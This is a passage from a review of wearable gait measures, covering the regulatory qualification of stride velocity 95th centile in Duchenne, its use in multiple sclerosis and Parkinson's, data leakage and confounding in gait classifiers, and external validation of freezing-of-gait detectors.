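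| Decline on stable steroid treatment | 81 at 3 months, 28 at 12 months | Median fall of 0.044 m/s, then 0.204 m/s |
| Response to starting steroids | 11 | Median gain of 0.090 m/s at 3 months and 0.211 m/s at 6 months |

The three clinic tests were the six-minute walk, a timed climb of four stairs and the North Star Ambulatory Assessment, which scores 17 movements such as standing up and hopping. According to the developers, SV95C detected decline earlier than any of these tests.

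The decline in stride velocity is less certain at three months than at twelve. Different numbers of boys contributed data at each time point, and among the 17 followed for the whole year, the decline was not statistically significant until six months. Stride velocity fell by about 0.20 m/s over the year both in these 17 boys and in the analysis of all available data.

The steroid result comes closest to what a trial needs because it shows the measure rising after treatment begins. But it comes from 11 boys with no comparison group, and the changes at nine and twelve months were not significant. The agency's human medicines committee concluded only that the results "suggest some sensitivity" to improvement.

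Greater responsiveness should mean smaller trials, which matters in a rare disease. *Real-world walking speed as a digital biomarker and outcome measure* cites an estimate that 14 patients per arm would be enough with SV95C, while a past trial of the drug ataluren needed about 105 per arm with the walk test. The two figures are not directly comparable. The 14 would be enough to detect a drug that halts the decline completely within six months, in boys selected as likely to decline, whereas the 105 were meant to detect a difference of 30 m after 48 weeks. Detecting a drug that only halved the decline would take about 56 boys per arm instead of 14.

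### The committee's objections

The developers had surveyed 549 patients or caregivers, some of them affected by other muscle diseases, and 52 health professionals. All groups considered top walking speed meaningful, but less important than climbing stairs, avoiding falls, getting in and out of a chair or bed unaided, and being able to walk at all. Patients with Duchenne thought that less fatigue and walking farther would best represent an improvement. The committee also noticed that nobody had asked how much a faster stride would improve the quality of walking or widen the area in which a boy could get around. *Submission of comments on 'Draft Qualification Opinion for Stride velocity 95th centile'* (2023), from EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, supported qualification but suggested developing secondary endpoints based on the abilities that patients had ranked higher.

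A second objection was that, although boys with a high SV95C tended to do well in the clinic tests, the boys whose SV95C fell most were not reliably the ones whose clinic results fell most. The developers replied that the clinic tests were too insensitive to detect short-term decline. The committee partly agreed, but pointed out that those tests do detect decline over twelve months, so changes in the two measures should have matched more closely by then.

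Measurement error may also partly explain the weak correlation. The error in the difference between two readings is √2 × 0.07, or about 0.10 m/s. If the boys' true changes had, for example, a standard deviation of 0.10 m/s as well, only half the variance in the measured changes would be real. Even a perfect clinic test could then reach a correlation of only about 0.7 with the measured changes, and a real one would do worse. A weak correlation is therefore equally compatible with a valid measure and with one that follows something other than the disease. Only longer follow-up of more patients can distinguish the two.

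The committee's third objection was to the threshold. The developers proposed that a fall of 0.10 to 0.20 m/s would be clinically meaningful, partly because 0.10 exceeds the measurement error of 0.07 m/s. But 0.07 is the error of a single reading, and a change is calculated from two, so its error is larger. By the usual 95% standard, a change has to reach 0.194 m/s to exceed that error. With a measurement error of 0.07, about 16% of boys whose speed had not changed would appear to have lost more than 0.10 m/s.

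The anchors were no stronger. They were clinicians' ratings for 12 boys and parents' questionnaires for 15, from a trial that ended early because the drug did not work. The four boys whom clinicians rated as improved had slowed by an average of 0.175 m/s. Boys rated as worse had slowed by only 0.07 m/s more than those rated as stable. The ratings followed the boys' speed at the end of the trial quite closely, but not their change in speed. This suggests that the clinicians were judging how well each boy walked that day, which would make their ratings a poor anchor for change.

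Using the six-minute walk as the anchor gave a larger gap, of 0.147 m/s. The committee rejected this as well, because distance covered in a fixed time is practically a speed, which makes the test too similar to stride velocity to establish what change is clinically meaningful. It concluded that the proposed threshold had only limited support. *Evidentiary basis of the first regulatory qualification* (2024), the developers' account, nevertheless describes a change of 0.10 to 0.20 m/s as clinically meaningful, although the agency qualified only the measure and not that threshold.

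### Why the agency qualified it anyway

The committee's reasoning starts from the six-minute walk test, which companies had used as a primary endpoint more often than any other measure in boys who can still walk. The test captures only one day, often after a tiring journey, and a child may walk considerably farther if someone offers a reward. But regulators accept it, so developers of a measure that can replace it do not have to prove from scratch that walking matters.

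The committee next argues that SV95C is "highly correlated" with the walk test. That is generous for a correlation of 0.66, which means that the two measures share about 43% of the variation in the patients' rank order. Elsewhere in the same opinion, the committee calls the correlations "reasonable" and notes that the link is weaker among faster boys.

The committee also said that SV95C is more sensitive to decline than the walk test, and concluded that a trial may use it instead. This argument is somewhat weak, because if SV95C falls while the walk test stays the same, the two are not interchangeable as measures of change, which is what a trial needs them for. Greater sensitivity is an advantage only if the additional change in SV95C reflects the disease, and the poor correlation between changes in the two measures leaves it unclear whether it does.

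The opinion's two conditions, that the trial be a superiority trial and that established secondary endpoints support the result, address much of this weakness. The committee stated that meeting the primary endpoint does not by itself make the trial a success. If a drug made a boy's fastest strides faster but did not improve his endurance or his ability to climb stairs or stand up, the secondary endpoints should show this. Allowing only superiority trials also makes sense while the threshold is missing, because researchers who want to show that a drug is no worse than another must first state how large a loss would be acceptable.

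The draft opinion suggested that the demand for supporting endpoints might have been lighter if the threshold had been established. EFPIA objected that the six-minute walk test also requires supporting endpoints, and the final text omits this suggestion. EFPIA also asked the agency to delete the warning about what counts as a successful trial, but the agency kept it. The agency did agree to EFPIA's request to lower the minimum age from five to four, after seeing that 29 children aged four to five wore the sensor as consistently as older ones. This is evidence that young children will wear the sensor, but SV95C is still only expected to perform equally well in them.

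On balance, the decision is defensible. In a blinded randomised trial, random error does not favour the drug, and the supporting endpoints guard against an isolated gain in speed. However, the evidence in the file is not enough to conclude that a particular gain is large enough to matter to a boy and his family.

*Real-world walking speed as a digital biomarker and outcome measure* reports that by February 2026, five phase 3 trials had used SV95C as a secondary endpoint, including EMBARK, a gene therapy trial. One had published results, which the review says confirmed the measure's good metric properties. This finding concerns stability and correlation, and a drug that improved both SV95C and the established tests would be much stronger evidence.

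### The same measure in multiple sclerosis

In *Stride-level measurement of gait as an early sensitive marker of disability progression*, Poleur, Willekens and colleagues measured SV95C in adults with multiple sclerosis. The 78 participants, from Belgium and France, wore a sensor on each ankle for up to three months at the start and again after a year. Reliability was as high as in Duchenne, with an ICC of 0.97 and a standard error of 0.06 m/s, which implies a minimal detectable change of about 0.17 m/s. Wear times were also similar, with a minimum of 50 hours for a usable value and a target of 180 hours.

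After a year, SV95C had fallen in both progressive and relapsing multiple sclerosis. In the progressive form, the average fall was 0.94 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. The ratio for the EDSS, the established disability scale, was 0.72, so SV95C was somewhat more sensitive to change. In the relapsing form, the ratio for SV95C was only 0.32, and the fall was barely significant (p = 0.049). The EDSS did not change significantly in that group, and the timed 25-foot walk improved slightly.

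As in Duchenne, the measure did less well against patients' own accounts. Changes in SV95C had a correlation of only −0.27 with changes in scores on a walking questionnaire, which was not significant in 47 people. SV95C also did not distinguish people whose questionnaire score had clearly worsened from everyone else. Patients may not notice gradual decline, or the sensor may be measuring something they do not much care about. The study cannot show which explanation is right, so Poleur and colleagues' suggestion that SV95C could serve as a surrogate endpoint is premature.

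Seventeen participants, all with the relapsing form, had no follow-up visit, six of them because a study site reorganised. Another relapsed just after the first visit, lost the ability to walk and left without recording any data, so the steepest decline in the study does not appear in its results. The study also had no healthy comparison group, so normal ageing could account for part of the fall. Roche paid for the study, and three authors work for Sysnav. The team is now collecting data from an independent group outside Europe, which should be a better test.

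### Slow decline in Parkinson's disease

Yearly changes in walking speed can be small, as they are in Parkinson's disease. In the six-year study that *Can Digital Mobility Assessment Enhance the Clinical Assessment of Disease Severity* reports in full, patients slowed by 0.021 m/s a year in bouts longer than ten seconds (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.037) and controls by 0.011 m/s (0.006 to 0.017). Participants wore a lower-back sensor for a week at 18, 36, 54 and 72 months, so the recordings span four and a half years.

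The part of the decline due to the disease is harder to estimate. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives 0.010 m/s a year, but a model that compared the groups directly put the difference at 0.017 m/s, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.030. The simple averages show no difference, since both groups were 0.04 m/s slower at the last visit than at the first. However, different people attended different visits, and the average patient contributed only about two recordings. The model accounts for this by following individuals, but the finding then depends on how well it handles the missing visits.

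The result also depended on bout length. In walks of more than a minute, patients did not slow significantly, and their rate of decline did not differ from that of the controls. Perhaps only the fitter patients still took such walks, or perhaps some difficulties appear in shorter walks but not in long, steady ones. Over the same period, the clinicians' motor score, in which gait accounts for only 4 of 108 points, worsened by 1.86 points a year, but this was not linked to the change in walking speed.

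### When a group trend smaller than the individual error is usable

An annual fall of 0.02 m/s in Parkinson's, or a three-month fall of 0.044 m/s in Duchenne, is far smaller than the change anyone could detect in a single patient. Trials can still use such trends, because the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the number of people:

standard error of the average change = standard deviation of individual changes ÷ √(number of people)

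If individual changes in Duchenne had a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s, the average change for 81 boys would have a standard error of 0.017 m/s. A fall of 0.044 m/s would be 2.6 times the standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

This works only for random errors, not for an error that grows with disability. A placebo group helps with systematic errors only if they affect both groups equally, as a seasonal shift would.

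The number of patients also rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups,

patients per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation of individual changes ÷ difference)²

If the standard deviation is 0.09 m/s, a two-year Parkinson's trial of a drug that removes all of the extra decline would need about 110 patients per group using the direct estimate of 0.017 m/s a year, which would put the groups 0.034 m/s apart. Using the subtracted figure of 0.010 m/s a year, it would need over 300 per group. In either case, a trial of a drug that removed half of the extra decline would need four times as many patients. Even a trial large enough to detect a difference of 0.02 m/s would leave open whether patients would notice it.

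Measurement error still limits what SV95C can show about one person. Two participants in the multiple sclerosis study had relapses during the year, and their SV95C dropped by 0.07 and 0.08 m/s. Their questionnaire scores clearly worsened, but a neurologist who saw only the sensor data could not have distinguished either drop from ordinary variation. Longer recording helps somewhat. Averaging two months of wear instead of one at both baseline and follow-up would lower the minimal detectable change in Duchenne from 0.19 to about 0.14 m/s, if the errors in the two months are independent.

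## Confounding and data leakage: what a gait classifier has learned

A model trained to output the probability of Parkinson's disease can do well in a test and still be no use to a doctor with a new patient. It may recognise people from its training data, or it may do well only because the patients in the study were older and slower than the controls.

Developers usually report the performance of such a model as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of patients the model catches against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen control:

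AUROC = patient-control pairs ranked correctly ÷ all patient-control pairs

Suppose three patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three controls score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The patient scores higher in eight of the nine patient-control pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With more than two groups, researchers can compare each group with all the others and average the results. Guessing still gives 0.5. The AUROC does not show why the patients scored higher.

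### Leakage: the same people in training and testing

Developers often cut a long recording into windows a few seconds long and train the model on those. Suppose 10 people with Parkinson's and 10 without contribute 100 windows each, and the developer sets aside a fifth of the data for testing.

| | Split by window | Split by person |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1,600 windows from 20 people | 1,600 windows from 16 people |
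| Test data | 400 windows from the same 20 people | 400 windows from 4 other people |
| Accuracy of a model that only recognises people | About 100% | About 50% |

With the split by window, the training data contain about 80 windows from the same person as each test window, with the same stride, shoes and slightly crooked sensor. A model can find the most similar training window and copy its diagnosis, and it would be right almost every time, even if someone had assigned the diagnoses by coin toss. With the split by person, copying is right only half the time. To do better, the model must find something that patients have in common.

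A test set of four people is too small to judge a model, so researchers usually use cross-validation, repeating the split until each person has been in the test set once. The sample size is still 20 people, even though they contribute 2,000 windows. If the model classifies 15 of the 20 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 53% to 89%. Treating the windows as independent would narrow that interval to about 73% to 77%.

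Real datasets can have even more windows per person. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026) uses a public Parkinson's gait database that yields 51,129 windows from 165 people, or about 310 each. Each window's input lasts 1.28 seconds and a new window starts every 0.64 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their input. Splitting the windows at random would leave many test windows overlapping with training windows.

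### Evidence that models recognise people

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues measured this effect, which they call identity confounding, in smartphone data from people with Parkinson's and controls (*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, 2019). They gave each person a random diagnosis, applied it to all of that person's recordings, and retrained the model. Random diagnoses are unrelated to disease, so an AUROC consistently above 0.5 must come from the model recognising individuals.

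For voice recordings from 22 people, the AUROC with diagnoses assigned at random centred on 0.95, and the real diagnoses did no better. The model had learned to tell people apart and little or nothing about Parkinson's. In a finger-tapping task with the same number of people, the real diagnoses did beat the random ones, so that model had also learned something about the disease. Recognising individuals contributed less in groups of 240 and 290 people, who are harder to tell apart. Inclusion in those groups also required only 10 recordings per person instead of 100, which would have added to the difficulty.

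This analysis did not cover the smartphone study's walking task. Later work found the same effect in other signals. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, a model tested on randomly split movement records identified the child every time. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* describes a model trained only to recognise people from their brain waves. When the researchers replaced each predicted identity with that person's diagnosis, the AUROC for depression was 1.000. Splitting the data by person still gave 0.959, so leakage can inflate a result even when the signal is real.

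Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, reused one of the 2019 study's voice datasets, which covers 32 people. When they split the recordings by person instead of at random, the AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.780. The model used with the split by person also gave extra weight to the smaller group, so the split may not explain the whole drop. They also tested a model that estimates the severity of Parkinson's from voice. It explained about 10% of the variation in severity when they split the data by recording, but did slightly worse than predicting the average for everyone when they split it by person.

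Evidence from gait is consistent with this. *Region-Specific Information-Theoretic Feature Representation of Wearable Plantar Insole Signals* reports a best accuracy for recognising Parkinson's from pressure under the feet of 0.967 when single gait cycles were split at random and 0.856 when one person at a time was left out. The second figure is for whole recordings rather than single cycles, so leakage may not explain the entire gap.

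Data leakage also affects estimates of physical measures. Santos, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-Held-Out Evaluation of Deep Ground Reaction Force Estimators Across Two Laboratories*, trained models to estimate the force between foot and floor from body movements. Putting trials from the same person in both the training and test data raised R², the share of variation explained, by 0.04 to 0.19.

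*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* argues that splitting by person is not always right. It argues that the theoretical case for the rule disappears if a person's recordings are statistically independent of one another, and that splitting by person can leave different kinds of people in the training and test sets. The second objection is partly valid in small studies, where the training set may include no one similar to the person being tested. Recruiting more people reduces this problem. Chaibub Neto and colleagues saw signs of it in their own data, but it cannot explain why random diagnoses were so predictable.

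The intended use should determine how the data are split into training and test sets. A diagnostic model will be used on people who were not in its training data, so it should be tested on such people. If a device is calibrated to each wearer and then monitors that wearer for years, it is reasonable to train on earlier weeks and test on later ones.

### How common the problem is

An earlier review cited by Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that 28 of 62 papers had split repeated measurements by record rather than by person. *Machine Learning Models for Parkinson Disease* (Tabashum, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 113 studies published between January 2020 and April 2021, covering gait, voice, brain scans and other data. Only 74 (65.5%) had a held-out test set. That figure is now mainly of historical interest and does not measure leakage, because a held-out set can still contain windows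 from people in the training data.

The closest newer count comes from a related field, foot force estimation, where Santos and colleagues examined 40 models published from 2013 to 2026. Twenty-one were tested on people who were not in the training data. Seven either did not separate people between the training and test data or had a within-person result as their main finding. For the other 12, the data split was not reported. The results for nearly half the models are therefore hard to interpret.

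### Confounding: when patients differ in other ways

Splitting by person prevents a model from recognising individuals, but it does not remove confounding. A confounder is a characteristic, such as age, that differs between patients and controls and also affects the signal. If the patients in a study are 20 years older than the controls, the patients held out for testing will also be older than the controls, and a model that detects age will score well on the test.

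Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-Level Classification of Osteonecrosis of the Femoral Head*, trained a model on 4,268 gait cycles from 51 people, 21 of whom had osteonecrosis (death of bone tissue) in the hip joint. They never split one person's gait cycles between the training and test data, and the model reached an AUROC of 0.956. But the median age was 25 for controls and 46 for patients, and a model given only each person's age scored 0.981. The gait score was still associated with the disease after adjustment for age, with an odds ratio of about 18, but the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 1,674. The abstract reports the gait result but not the age result.

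### The 2026 audit of a public gait benchmark

The most thorough check of this kind is Wang, Xia and Zhang's 2026 audit, *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy*. They used a public database of five-minute walks recorded with force sensors under the feet. After removing one record with a failed sensor, they had data from 63 people: 16 controls, 15 people with Parkinson's, 19 with Huntington's disease and 13 with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Huntington's is an inherited brain disease that causes involuntary movements, and ALS destroys the nerve cells that control muscles.

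Wang and colleagues calculated 37 features from each walk. Nine, such as cadence and average stride duration, depend directly on walking speed. Another 12 describe how much the timing varies, 10 describe patterns in that variation over many strides, and six compare the left and right sides. A model trained on the other 62 people then assigned each person to one of the four groups.

The average AUROC was 0.832 (95% confidence interval 0.759 to 0.904), well above anything produced by chance. Wang and colleagues also trained models without gait data, and those using only age, sex, height, weight and body mass index reached 0.812. The difference of 0.020 was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from −0.086 to +0.120.

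The table gives the AUROC for telling each group from the other three.

| Group | Median age | 37 gait features | Gait features adjusted for age and speed | Age and speed only | Five body measurements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 35 | 0.927 | 0.727 | 0.822 | 0.775 |
| Parkinson's disease | 68 | 0.699 | 0.679 | 0.756 | 0.864 |
| Huntington's disease | 47 | 0.812 | 0.804 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
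| ALS | 62 | 0.891 | 0.815 | 0.752 | 0.935 |
| Average | | 0.832 | 0.756 | 0.743 | 0.812 |

For Parkinson's, age alone scored 0.832, so knowing how old someone was worked better than all 37 gait features.

However, two models with the same AUROC may use different information. Stride timings do not contain anyone's weight, so the 0.812 does not prove that the gait model relied on body measurements. It does show that a score of 0.832 is not evidence of disease detection in this group. The database gives a median height of 1.92 m for the Parkinson's patients, with an upper quartile of 2.00 m, which suggests recording errors, but the result for age alone does not depend on those heights.

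Changes to the gait model give evidence that it relied on speed and age. Removing the nine speed-dependent features lowered the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.755, and adjusting all 37 features for age and speed lowered it to 0.756. Wang and colleagues also selected 28 people, seven per group, so that the groups had the same age distribution. In this subset, the full model still reached 0.791, but removing the speed-dependent features lowered the AUROC to 0.585 (0.443 to 0.715), which is compatible with guessing.

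That average combines very different results across the groups. In the age-matched sample, the reduced model still separated controls (0.796) and Huntington's (0.789) from the rest, but failed for Parkinson's (0.469) and ALS (0.286). With seven people per group, one person can change these figures substantially.

Huntington's disease was the exception. Its AUROC fell only from 0.812 to 0.804 after adjustment and did not fall in the age-matched sample. The model identified these patients mainly by irregular stride timing, which is plausible for a disease with involuntary movements and agrees with earlier gait research. However, this finding is based on 19 people from one database.

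### A second cohort with a different shortcut

Wang and colleagues repeated the audit on 110 people from another public database, 63 with Parkinson's and 47 controls. The median ages were close (67 and 63), but the patients walked more slowly (1.08 m/s compared with 1.25 m/s). The gait model scored 0.828. Age alone scored 0.545 and the five body measurements 0.465, so neither was a useful shortcut any more. Walking speed alone scored 0.746.

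The gait model's advantage over speed was 0.082 (interval −0.023 to +0.189). The model probably used something besides speed, but 110 people were not enough to establish this. Removing the nine speed-dependent features made almost no difference this time (0.825), perhaps because variability also depends on speed. A developer who had checked only for age, the main problem in the first database, would have missed the shortcut in the second.

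A classifier can also use the recording site as a shortcut. In the second cohort, a model predicted from gait which of two sites had recorded a person, with an AUROC of 0.949. This did no harm because both sites had a similar mix of patients and controls. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (Sifat, Akter and colleagues, 2026) examines a dataset without that balance. Of its 133 people, 49 came from a site that had recorded only Parkinson's patients, 49 from a site with only controls, and 35 from a Seattle site with both.

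A model given only the site scored 0.955, compared with 0.882 for 159 gait features from a pressure-sensing walkway. Adding the gait features to site, age and sex did not improve the result. Within the Seattle group, the gait model scored only 0.668 (interval 0.477 to 0.836). The sites had used the same equipment models and protocol, so the difference may lie in who was recruited or in how staff ran the test, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

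### Is slowness a confounder or a symptom?

Adjusting for walking speed can remove real signal, because slow walking is part of Parkinson's. If two groups were the same age and the disease did nothing except reduce walking speed by 0.2 m/s, adjusting for speed would bring the AUROC down to 0.5, even though the disease caused everything the model had detected. Adjusting for age should leave the effect of the disease, because Parkinson's does not make anyone older and an age gap between the groups comes from recruitment.

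In the second cohort, adjusting for age and speed lowered the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.741. That drop does not prove that the model had used an illegitimate shortcut, and Wang and colleagues misleadingly call speed a demographic variable. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the confounders from the disease in either database. Doing so would require patients and controls matched on both age and speed, and they know of no such public dataset for these diseases.

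Despite this objection, if the classifier's accuracy comes from slowness, a stopwatch would do the same job, so the developer has to show what the model adds. Speed is therefore more useful as a baseline to beat than as a variable to adjust for. The same is true of age in a diagnostic tool, because although Parkinson's becomes more common with age, the doctor already knows how old the patient is.

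Telling one disease from another is harder because many diseases slow people down. The model's most confident mistake in the audit was giving a 73% probability of ALS to a Parkinson's patient with long, slow strides. A fair test would compare people who have different diseases but walk at the same speed.

In a drug trial, a score that depends on walking speed will improve whenever patients walk faster, whether or not the drug has affected the disease. If faster walking is the aim, investigators can report speed itself.

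### A procedure for checking a classifier

Most of these checks need no new patients and cost little compared with building the model.

1. **Split by person.** All of a person's recordings go into either the training or the test data. Identification numbers are not always enough. *IMU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for wrist sensors, found one person listed under two numbers, with one copy in the training data and the other in the test data. Every model recognised that person's activities best, with an accuracy of 0.88 to 1.00, compared with 0.38 to 0.88 for the other five test participants.

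2. **Nest the tuning.** Developers also choose settings and features, and if they use the test people to do so, information leaks even when the split is by person. In nested cross-validation, they make these choices again in each round, using only that round's training people. Datta and Miranda Soberanis show the cost of skipping this step with gene-activity data from 59 people. Choosing the most informative genes from the whole group before splitting gave an AUROC of 0.998, and choosing them within the training data gave 0.711. In the 113-study review, 38.9% of studies did not report how they tuned their models and another 27.4% did it ad hoc.

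3. **Fit a baseline without gait data.** It should include age, sex, height, weight and recording site, with walking speed as a separate baseline. The baseline needs the same choice of model types as the gait model. Wang and colleagues first used a type that suits many features better than a few, and the body measurements scored only 0.751. A simpler type raised this to 0.812. The developer should then add the gait features to the baseline and see whether the result improves.

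4. **Run a permutation test.** The developer shuffles the diagnoses between people many times, repeats the whole test each time, and calculates

   p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real data) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

In the audit's first database, none of 1,000 random shuffles of the diagnoses scored above 0.666, so p was 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 shuffles. This rules out chance but not confounding, because shuffling breaks the link between diagnosis and age as well as the link between diagnosis and gait. When Sifat and colleagues shuffled diagnoses only within each site, which preserves the link between site and diagnosis, the AUROC still averaged 0.867. However, 98 of the 133 diagnoses could not change because they came from sites where everyone was in the same group.

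5. **Adjust for confounders.** Using the training people only, the developer estimates how each feature changes with age and subtracts that part from everyone's data. Estimating it in healthy people alone would avoid subtracting an effect of the disease, but it requires controls of all ages. Adjustment can also backfire. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, show that subtraction can leave tiny traces of the confounder, which flexible models then exploit. In their example of diagnosing attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from speech, adjusting for depression made the model look more accurate than it was. To check for this, the developer can scramble the features before adjusting them. Any score above 0.5 is then a warning, although a score of 0.5 does not rule out the problem. Wang and colleagues used a flexible model of this kind, so their adjusted 0.756 may be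 too high.

6. **Match the groups.** The developer repeats the test on patients and controls of similar age, which does not depend on a correction formula. The price is a smaller sample. Matching four groups by age cost the audit 35 of its 63 people. In the second cohort, Wang and colleagues could form 47 pairs with an average age difference of less than a year, and the AUROC fell by only 0.015. The patients in those pairs still walked more slowly than their partners, so matching by age had left the speed shortcut in place.

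## External validation: testing a fixed model on new people, devices and places

A gait model can pass every check for leakage and confounding on one dataset and still fail at another hospital. External validation means testing a fixed model on data from people, places or devices not used to build it. Qi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Biomarkers for Parkinson Disease*, reviewed 40 studies of deep-learning models for freezing of gait. They found an average accuracy of 0.92 and an average AUROC of 0.91, but concluded that these models still lack external validation.

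Several weaker tests resemble external validation. In a held-out split, the developer sets aside some of the study's own participants for testing, but they came to the same clinic and wore the same sensors as the rest. Cross-validation trains a new model for each split, so it tests a way of building models rather than one finished model. Retraining at a new site also produces a different model, so a good result shows that the method works there but provides little evidence about the original model.

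Titles do not reliably show which test researchers ran. Lin and Grewal (2026), in *Deep Learning for Freezing of Gait Detection*, describe their work as cross-dataset validation. They trained and tested a network on ten people in a laboratory, then trained and tested the same design on recordings from people at home. The F1 score was 0.9999 in the laboratory and 0.55 at home, but they never tested a model trained on one dataset on the other. The comparison shows that the home dataset is harder. Lin and Grewal call the gap an 83% reduction, which is the difference divided by the home score. Relative to the laboratory score, the drop is 45%. The laboratory score is suspiciously high, since even trained raters do not agree that closely on what counts as a freeze.

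### What can change, and what a pass shows

| What changes | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| People only | The model has learned more than the habits of its first participants |
| Clinic | Its accuracy does not depend on one site's corridor, staff or referrals |
| Country | It tolerates differences in health care, daily habits and build |
| Sensor model | It tolerates other hardware, sampling rates and noise |
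| Body position | It relies on movements that both positions record |
| Walking task | It works outside the exercise it was trained on |
| Label definition | Its output also fits other experts' idea of the condition |

A model that holds up under one kind of change may still fail under another. Moving the sensor to a different part of the body is probably the hardest change. *A multi-level annotated sensor dataset of gait freezing manifestations and severity* summarises work in which the AUROC for detecting freezing was 0.91 to 0.92 with sensors on the ankles, 0.77 on the lower back and 0.64 on the wrist. If the wrist signal contains that much less information about freezing, a model trained on ankle data is unlikely to work on the wrist.

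When an external test changes several things at once, such as the people and the device, passing it is stronger evidence, but a failure is harder to explain. A model can also pass by relying on a shortcut, as with walking speed in the second cohort of Wang and colleagues' audit.

Public datasets also become less useful for external validation as developers reuse them. *The evolution of trends and technology in wearable sensors* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 studies of fall detection in people with neurodegenerative diseases, nearly all of them with Parkinson's. The median study had 14 participants. Of the 35 studies that used an existing dataset, 16 used the same ten-person laboratory dataset, which Lin and Grewal also chose. Once developers have spent years choosing designs that do well on those ten people, the dataset no longer provides a fully external test.

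### Why the model must stay fixed

Everything that affects the output has to stay fixed, including the filters, the scaling constants, the rule for missing data and the cut-off. Adjusting any of these to fit the outside data turns those data into training data.

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a classifier that all guess at random, independently of one another, and tests each on an outside group of ten patients and ten controls. Each version has about a 6% chance of classifying at least 14 of the 20 people correctly. The chance that at least one version does so is about 70%. If the developer reports only that version, readers see an external accuracy of 70% or more for a classifier that guesses at random.

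A clinic can still adjust a fixed model after running the original version and recording the result. The adjusted model needs new test data.

### Ranking can survive a move when probabilities do not

The AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients above healthy people. Calibration is how closely the model's predicted probabilities match how often the disease occurs. For example, among people to whom a calibrated model gives a 0.8 probability of Parkinson's, about 80% have the disease.

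A model can keep the same AUROC on a new device and still start missing patients, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a different sensor halves every score, the order and the AUROC stay the same. But with a cut-off of 0.5, a patient who used to score 0.9 now scores 0.45, and the model misses them.

Lin and Grewal found the reverse problem in home data. Some of their models had an AUROC above 0.95 and an F1 score below 0.10, because they ranked the windows correctly but labelled nearly all of them as freezing.

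Calibration can also fail when the sensor and the disease are exactly the same and only the share of ill people changes. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are really ill, depends on that share:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.85, and a developer and a screening programme each test 10,000 people.

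| | Half are ill | 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 5,000 | 100 |
| Ill people flagged | 4,250 | 85 |
| Healthy people flagged | 750 | 1,485 |
| Positive predictive value | 85% | 5% |

In the screening programme, about 18 of every 19 people flagged are healthy, even though the model is no worse than before. Studies often enrol equal numbers of patients and controls because this is efficient, but hardly any clinic sees such a mix.

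A stated probability shifts in the same way. If a model learned its probabilities from a sample in which half the people were ill, the correction for a new setting is

new odds = old odds × (odds of illness in the new setting ÷ odds of illness in the old one)

Suppose a model developed in a study where half the participants were ill gives someone a 0.8 probability of illness, which is odds of 4 to 1. Where only 1% of people are ill, the odds before the test are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. This correction leaves everyone's rank unchanged, so readers can't tell from the AUROC alone that it is needed. It is valid only if patients and healthy people walk as they did in the original study. Screening finds milder cases, so sensitivity would probably fall too.

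### A freezing detector in six outside cohorts

A large public machine-learning contest, whose results appeared in 2024, tested models for detecting freezing of gait. Entrants trained their models on 924 single-accelerometer recordings, and the organisers scored them on 1,336 others. The winning model had a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.94. Its estimates of the share of time people spent frozen agreed well with human raters' estimates (ICC above 0.87). However, the organisers kept the tasks, sensors and labelling rules much the same in both sets, so the contest mainly tested the models on new people.

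In *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units*, Yang, Carlon and colleagues (2026) changed far more between training and testing. They trained a network on 85 people from KU Leuven in Belgium and tested it on 256 people from six outside cohorts. The table shows the network's agreement with video raters on the share of time frozen, before and after fine-tuning (further training) on 50 minutes of labelled local recordings.

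| Cohort | People | Sensors used | Average freeze (s) | ICC, original model | ICC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven (training cohort) | 85 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.886 | |
| Xuanwu | 12 | 2 | 13.8 | 0.824 | 0.845 |
| Stanford | 7 | 5 | 6.2 | 0.616 | 0.847 |
| Twente | 21 | 1 | 13.3 | 0.610 | 0.838 |
| Radboud | 25 | 5 | 7.6 | 0.481 | 0.761 |
| Mobilise-D | 156 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.426 | 0.478 |
| Federal University of ABC | 35 | 1 | 9.3 | 0.417 | 0.625 |
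| Average of outside cohorts | | | | 0.562 | 0.732 |

The causes of the drop differed between cohorts. At Radboud, patients had to stop on purpose during the walk, and the model mistook many of these stops for freezes. At Stanford, the raters seem to have counted long spells of shuffling as freezing, which the Leuven raters had not. Where a cohort had only one or two sensors, the researchers filled the missing channels with zeros, and the model produced many more false alarms. But Xuanwu had the best result with only two sensors, so the number of sensors does not fully explain the drop.

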